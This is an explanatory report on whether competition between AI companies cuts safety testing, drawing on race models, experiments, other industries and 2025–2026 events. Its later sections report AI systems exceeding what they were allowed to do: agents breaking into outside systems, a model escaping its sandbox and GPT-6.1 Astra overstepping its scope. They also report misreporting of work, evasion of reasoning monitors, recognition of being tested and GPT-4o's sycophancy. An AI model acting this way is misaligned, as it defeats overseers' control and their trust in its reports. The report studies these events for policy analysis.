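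The hurdles of 8.25 and 2.75 percent also depend on these assumptions, because they include the fitted strength of the contest. In the case with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent. So Gan's figures are best read as showing that two modest incentives can combine into a large one.

### More competitors, open research and one company's restraint

In Gan's model, each company races harder as more companies join. With two companies, each puts 11 percent of its computing into capability research. With three, each puts in 50 percent, and with four or five, 95 percent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. These results assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may do less research as their number grows,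 but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

A new competitor may also draw on the same staff, money and chips as the existing ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

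They also find a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching general AI. Above it, firms race even though they expect reaching it to be worth less than nothing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe on arrival depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some conditions, so the effect of breaking up or merging AI companies on safety depends on the conditions.

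Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the systems of all three, so each would take the whole hazard into account. Even a short delay in publication would bring back part of the contest, as would any research that companies keep private. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings, and any harm that outsiders might do with published research.

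If one company alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The rivals could even speed up in response if the prize is small compared with the value each company keeps whoever wins.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't change how much each company gains from speeding up, and if the audits lead to more safety work, companies use part of the benefit to go faster.

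### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down when the hazard is high enough. Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using real options theory, which studies when to make an investment that can't be reversed. The danger of a serious mistake is normally a reason to wait, but Tan argues that this doesn't hold if a rival's mistake would hurt a developer just as much as its own.

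Suppose two players can each deploy a system, and whoever deploys first gets all of its value. Let V be the value of a working system, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the loss to each player from a disaster. Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a disaster is the same either way, so a player gains by deploying first whenever πV is greater than I.

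With V = 30, I = 10 and π = 80 percent, going first is better than waiting by 14, whether the loss from a disaster is 0, 100 or 1,000. If the loss is 100, a player expects to lose 6 by going first and 20 by waiting. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The cancellation depends on the two players being equally safe. Tan shows that a player who thinks its rival is less careful has an extra reason to go first, and cites statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this belief. By the same formula, a player who expects its rival to finish its tests has less reason to go first. The table gives the advantage of going first over letting the rival go first.

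| Cost of a disaster to each player | Rival's system 70% likely to be safe | Rival's system 80%, same as one's own | Rival's system 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14 | +14 | +14 |
| 100 | +24 | +14 | −1 |
| 1,000 | +114 | +14 | −136 |

The prospect of a larger disaster makes a developer rush if it distrusts its rival and wait if it trusts its rival. So the size of the danger matters less than whether each developer thinks the others are more careful than it is, and the developers most worried about AI may be the most willing to hurry.

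Tan also assumes that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. Fudenberg and Koh allow both firms to wait, so a developer's own restraint reduces the danger. Which model fits better probably depends on how close the rivals are to release. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush while nobody is close to release, because a leader who knows its rival is years behind can take time to test. Once release is near, monitoring could increase that pressure, because a player who learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan expects smaller disasters to change little, because the prize would be as large as before.

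### Reputation and liability

The models above mostly cover harm that falls on everyone. But much of the harm from a bad release falls on the developer that caused it, through lost customers, lawsuits and recalls, and in those cases competition can encourage testing.

Suppose the last tests take two months, each month of delay costs a developer $50 million, and the tests have a 5 percent chance of finding a serious fault. Finishing them pays only if releasing the system with that fault would cost the developer more than $2 billion. That cost depends on how quickly the fault shows, whether customers can tell whose system caused the harm, and whether a court or regulator would make the developer pay.

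Releasing early can pay when a rare fault could do more damage than the company is worth. If waiting costs $100 million and avoids a 0.5 percent chance of a fault that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm from releasing early is $5 billion, 50 times the cost of waiting. But a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so it expects to lose only $50 million and does better by releasing early. A company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose the full $5 billion, so it would finish the tests if the delay still cost it only $100 million.

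*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that strong competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. The author thinks companies still neglect research into rare catastrophes that haven't happened yet. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also says that companies can have a profit motive to build safe AI, when customers demand it or they fear costly regulation, but warns that a race may distort that incentive.

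Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent party before release and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the example with a disaster that costs each player 100, suppose the penalty is 70 and applies only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance. The expected penalty is then 14, which would cancel the advantage of 14. A penalty of 200, twice the cost of the disaster to one player, would make the developer as cautious as the two players together would want.

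Tan's formulas use a penalty of that kind, although the proposal describes a deposit that the developer loses after any uncertified release. If that loss were certain, a deposit of 14 would be enough. Either way, Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the method is better suited to severe but survivable harms.

Sharing the prize reduces the gain from deploying first. In the same example, a rule that gave the loser 40 percent of the value would remove the reason to deploy too early. If a disaster were ten times as harmful, the share would have to be 49 percent.

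### The conditions

Competition is likely to cut testing when:

- Skipping tests saves enough time to change who wins, and the developers are otherwise close in ability.
- Developers, or the governments behind them, think that losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster.
- Each developer expects a rival to release soon, and thinks that rival is no more careful than itself.
- A company can build a lead in secret before its rivals are able to react.
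- The harm would fall mainly on other people, or would be too rare for customers to notice and too large for the developer to pay for.
- More developers join the race, with the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found where skill decides most of the outcome and each team knows only its own ability.

Competition need not cut testing, and may encourage it, when:

- Faults show soon after release, and customers can trace them to the developer and switch to another.
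- Every developer needs a certificate or a deposit before release, so that none gains by doing without.
- One developer has a lead large enough that its closest rival couldn't catch up by skipping every precaution.
- Developers believe that the hazard is high, and each can see the others' internal systems soon enough to respond.
- A common rule sets the pace for everyone, or the developers share enough of the prize that coming first matters little.

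## What do experiments and other fields show about competition and care?

Race models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Real people may be more or less careful than these models predict. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games and from fields such as biology and medicine, where researchers can measure how careful the work was.

### An AI race played for small stakes

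*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more points in that round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe.

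The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were unsafe.

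Even a tiny lead is worth a lot in this game. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the cap is 60 percent. If both players always play safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one player makes a single unsafe move and the other always plays safe, the first wins the prize with a setback risk of under 7 percent and expects 103 points, while the other gets 8.6. If both make one unsafe move, they tie again and expect 56 each.

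Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often with a 90 percent cap than with a 60 percent cap. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to help predict how often that person played unsafe. After the first round, though, players chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time under both caps, and the choice between gambles did not help predict how often they played unsafe.

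The group with a 10 percent cap played unsafe more often, about 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added and recruited this group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent cap, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

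The findings behind the title came from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). At those odds, a player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time.

The size of this effect depends on the method. The preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, estimates a coefficient of 0.28, or about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more aggressive throughout, which without separate baselines would make each player's moves look like a response to the other's.

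The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the effect disappeared. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

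A larger limitation is that the experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe play, because every player faced one rival for the same prize under the same rules, and only the cap on risk changed. Testing that would take a comparison group, such as people who make the same choices with no rival, or who play for a prize that both can win. Some of them would probably play unsafe too, since the unsafe move always pays more in the round.

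The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI company would hurt its rivals and everyone else. The most useful thing the experiment offers is the hypothesis that a company is more likely to take a shortcut after seeing a rival take one.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with the human players.

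| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers also sorted the games into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones.

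Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move when the cap was low and almost never when it was high. This is a sensible rule for two identical players who must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe. Over nine rounds, each player gets 59 points if both always play safe. If both always play unsafe, each gets 61 with a 10 percent cap and 27 with a 60 percent cap.

Instructions affected the models' play far more than attitudes to risk affected people's. Describing a model's character as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

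It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The newer models probably do better, but nobody checked. Two of the models also played in groups of three to five, and their unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. The payoffs changed with group size, so we can't tell from these games what effect adding a competitor has.

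These results are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, because people run those companies. They would matter more if a company let AI agents decide when to release a system, since the agents' caution might then depend on a few words in their instructions.

### When researchers did vary the competition

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Leo Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019) compared people working with and without competition, which the race experiment did not do. Participants gathered data to guess a hidden fact, and could guess quickly or collect more data and be right more often. Some earned money for every correct guess, while others could lose the reward to a competitor who guessed first.

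In Tiokhin and Derex's experiment, participants with a competitor guessed on less information and were less accurate. The researchers had predicted this in a plan that the journal reviewed before they collected data. They found no clear evidence that competition made people work harder, so participants with a competitor were faster because they skipped checks. This is good evidence that a race for priority can cause carelessness, although the participants had no career, customers or reputation at stake.

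### Racing to publish protein structures

Scientists have careers at stake. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and teams usually don't know how far along their rivals are.

The field suits this question because its public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when teams did their work and scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One of the three scores Hill and Stein used is resolution, the finest detail that the data can show, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper is. They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

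Hill and Stein measured competition by whether separate teams were working on the same or a very similar protein at the same time, which happened for about 7 percent of the structures. This measure misses rivals who gave up early, and a team may fear a rival that doesn't exist. They therefore based their main comparison on each project's potential, meaning how many citations someone could have predicted from the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects with more potential should attract more rivals.

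Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of about 60 percent. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the quality scores followed a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure would score lower than about three quarters of the low-potential ones.

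Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins might also be harder to work on. Allowing for the size of the molecule made little difference to the link between potential and poor quality. The link was weaker in publicly funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive, and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. This suggests that the race for credit causes part of the link, though these groups may differ from university laboratories in other ways.

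The third check was a survey experiment across several sciences that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when the project seemed more competitive. The project was imagined, but their answers are consistent with the findings from the archive.

This is the strongest field evidence that racing lowers quality. The setting resembles AI development in its secrecy and its large reward for being first, but the consequences of poor work are much milder than in AI. Later teams repeated the work and recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost that Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Biologists can be fairly sure that a poor structure will hurt nobody and that someone will fix it, but AI companies can't assume either about their mistakes, so they may have more reason to check their work.

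### Drug reviews against a deadline

A deadline can lead people to rush even when they have no competitor. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and in return the agency aims to decide on each application by a set date. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came just before the deadline. The university's announcement called these drugs "fast-tracked", which is misleading because they were distinguished by when the FDA approved them.

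The paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, estimated that drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff then challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors but maintained that approvals just before the deadline led to more safety problems. The 5.5 figure still circulates, but it isn't a reliable measure of the effect.

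Later work supports the direction of this effect. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among these drugs. Without relying on the legal deadlines, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, 2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that these drugs have more reported harmful effects.

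Haste is only one possible explanation. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and still be arguing about the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives, and those drugs would cause more trouble however long the review took. The end-of-month pattern is harder to explain this way, because a doubtful drug is no more likely to reach its last review on the 30th than on the 10th. These comparisons also leave out that faster reviews get useful drugs to patients sooner.

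The FDA has no competitor, so the drug studies can't show that rivalry harms safety. They suggest that a deadline can weaken a review even when the reviewers gain nothing from approval. An AI company might therefore rush its last tests to meet a launch date its managers had chosen, even if it had no competitor, much as public impatience hurried the polio vaccine licences of 1955.

### When competition improves care

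England's National Health Service tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from the public bodies that bought care for patients. These bodies could see prices and waiting times but had little information about how many patients died. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage compared areas where hospitals had many rivals with areas where they had few. Where there was more competition, waiting times fell but deaths after heart attacks rose. They concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured aspects of quality to improve the figures people were watching.

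In 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could attract patients only by being better or more convenient. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how death rates changed after the reform in areas with more and less scope for competition. Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competition, at no extra cost.

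Critics objected that heart attack patients, whose deaths are the usual measure of quality, go wherever the ambulance takes them, so hospitals don't compete for them. One reply is that pressure to attract other patients improves management across the whole hospital. Nicholas Bloom, Propper and two colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely fought constituencies, so the number of hospitals in an area depends partly on politics and not only on hospital quality. Using this political influence, they estimated that one more rival hospital raised a management quality score by 0.4 standard deviations and heart attack survival by 9.7 percent.

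The two reforms suggest that competition improves safety when customers can see quality and providers cannot compete on price instead. Customers of AI companies notice invented facts or broken code, but not rare or hidden dangers. For those dangers, the AI market looks more like the English hospital market of the 1990s.

Sometimes customers don't want the safety. Car owners want to pass emissions tests, even though the pollution affects everyone. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two colleagues (2013), studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more local competitors passed more vehicles, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the car's owner as a customer.

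AI companies that hire their own safety evaluators could create the same incentive. An evaluator who expects to lose the next contract after a bad report has a reason to be lenient, and having more evaluators compete for the work would strengthen that reason. If a public body or an industry fund chose and paid the evaluators, a company could not respond to a bad report by switching to a more lenient one.

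## Has competition shortened safety testing at AI companies?

AI companies rarely publish how long they planned to test a model or which tests they skipped, so evidence on whether competition has shortened testing has to come from press reports, policy documents and whatever the companies disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts worked on, says that fast development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, that companies have reasons to keep important information private, and that there is little evidence of how well most safeguards work in practice.

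There is fair evidence that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests by 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety rules that take their rivals' behaviour into account. But no public case so far establishes that a company cut its testing because of competition and that harm resulted.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it causes a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6 percent if nobody adds safeguards, and between 5 and 10 percent with practical ones. These are informed opinions, and they don't show that any company shortened its safety testing.

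### Shorter tests and looser rules in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, released that April. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. METR also said it had examined o3 in a relatively short time before its release.

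OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is reasonable, since a program can do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. But automation speeds up tests a company already knows it wants, and the GPT-4 tester described discoveries that took time because nobody knew where to look. People close to the testing blamed competition for the shorter tests. Nobody has traced a particular harm to the short tests of o3.

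A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. One clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, so it isn't evidence that competition has shortened testing.

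The same month, OpenAI overruled some of its testers when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. By the company's own account, several expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 25 April because the trial users liked it. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

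Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI shortened the tests. The release was still premature, because OpenAI had a warning and didn't act on it. OpenAI didn't mention rivals, but companies compete for users' approval, so competition may have played an indirect part. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had encouraged anger and impulsive actions, so the release did harm some users.

Lawsuits over the original release of GPT-4o allege that OpenAI cut safety testing to compete and that the model harmed users. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that it had moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

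Other companies published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and added one in August. A company can test a model without publishing the results, so neither delay proves that testing was short, but until the reports came out, customers had to trust that the models had been adequately tested.

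The most visible case of competition influencing a release date came in December 2025. After Google's Gemini 3 did well, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives released GPT-5.2 even though some employees had asked for more time to improve it. Their request doesn't seem to have been about safety tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

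In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in the third version of its policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, and now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to commit alone while competitors were advancing quickly.

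Anthropic therefore gave competition as its reason, which is rare in this record. It changed a promise about future behaviour, and there is no sign that it cut a planned test as a result or that harm followed. The wider worry is that if every developer adopts a rule of this kind, each one's caution will depend on its least careful close rival, and a single company that ignores the danger can release the others from their commitments.

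### Harm before any release

The worst known incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

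The harm in these cases came from failed containment, not from shortened tests. Testing the same models for longer in the same environments would have given them more chances to get out. Companies in a hurry may well build poor containment, but no public evidence shows that this happened here. Infobae's Spanish-language article *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei as blaming Anthropic's incidents partly on imperfect filtering of faulty training environments.

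### Pauses and delays in 2026

Companies also held back during 2026, mostly after these incidents.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic limited access to Mythos | Its advanced hacking abilities | Released Mythos 5.2 in November |
| August | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it | Began its largest planned run on 28 August |
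| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Incidents during its own tests | Released Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages | First model at its Critical level for cybersecurity | Released a cheaper model at the same level in October |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resumed with internet access blocked |
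| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It overstepped its instructions and reported poorly on its work | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Training due to start in January |

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

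Some of these steps cost more than others. Pausing training postpones future products, whereas holding back a finished model gives up sales now. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work during its August pause. Its September pause didn't stop releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, launched the week after that pause began.

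OpenAI used its 11-day training pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that the agents found unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for the agents to escape undetected by its monitors. It fixed the flaws before resuming training, so in this case the delay allowed safety work that the company could cite.

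On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

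### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or run a new attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI's rules call for halting further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI had UK AISI and the research group Apollo Research run alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra, and initially gave only a limited set of organisations access to the model.

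By late October OpenAI had relaxed its caution about access and released GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also at the Critical level, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of its work and coding tools and to outside developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) also reports that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra and costs half as much as its predecessor. Wide access is a reasonable next step if those protections work, but otherwise it gives many more people the same abilities.

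OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up an October launch, though it had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at long tasks without human help. It said it did so because the model didn't stay within its authorised scope and didn't describe its own work well. This looks like the strongest case of safety winning over competition, but a company thinking only of sales might have held the model back too. Customers would notice both problems, and a model that does things nobody asked for is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

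OpenAI released the replacement model seven weeks later, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition between the two companies for business customers. The timing suggests that this competition influenced the release date, but no public evidence shows that it did, or that OpenAI dropped tests to meet the date.

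There is a dated record from one outside tester. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the risk that people could misuse the model in biology:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access.
- 30 October: it sent preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplied updated versions intended for release.
- 13 November: SecureBio delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

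SecureBio found that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, the first version of the model refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help evading the safety checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the weakness would have mattered only if someone got past the filters.

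The tester had 22 days between getting access and the model's release, which is longer than some testers had with o3 but far shorter than the six months with GPT-4. One tester in one field isn't enough to establish a trend, but the dates do show that outside testing can change a model before release when the company allows time to make a fix and check it.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, according to which GPT-6.2 was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The report didn't compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the model it replaced. GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising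 when it was being tested.

OpenAI tested for these faults, reported them and released the model anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI judged them minor or would have waited longer if Anthropic had not been close behind.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research runs continued.

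Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate, based on internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held for a year, Anthropic would advance almost 1.8 times as far as it did the year before, even if it made no progress for six weeks. The delay affects Anthropic's position against its rivals more than it affects the speed of the field.

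The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a harsher case. Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the day training starts. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed safety measures among the risks to its business. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

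The same post concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so something probably was delayed. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay alone because investors can sue. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, but the rise is weak evidence of the delay's cost because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

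Mythos is the better example of a costly delay. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that Anthropic told investors it had limited the model's release because of its hacking abilities and may have given up near-term revenue. The danger was mostly to people who weren't Anthropic's customers, so commercial self-interest explains this decision less easily than the one about GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the evidence is Anthropic's own account.

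Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that testing before release may miss some capabilities, and that it may have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense if it discovers them later. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the passage.

### What the pacing proposals ask for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for pacing AI development and warned that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

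Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second might break competition law, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant an exemption that would let competitors negotiate. The September plan therefore left Anthropic free to train and release models as fast as it liked until others agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the October prospectus the same way, and noted that Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. The November delay went somewhat further than the September plan.

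Under the evaluator pledge, outsiders can check whether a company follows its stated practices. They can report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic may remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. The evaluators only check and report, so the company still decides whether to train or release a model.

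Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's reply didn't commit xAI to anything.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, followed later that month. It covers Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company can still decide how fast it trains models and when it releases them.

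*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a block on models that pass certain capability levels without matching progress in safety. If Congress passed it, the law would apply to at least American companies, so none of them would lose ground to a domestic rival by finishing its tests.

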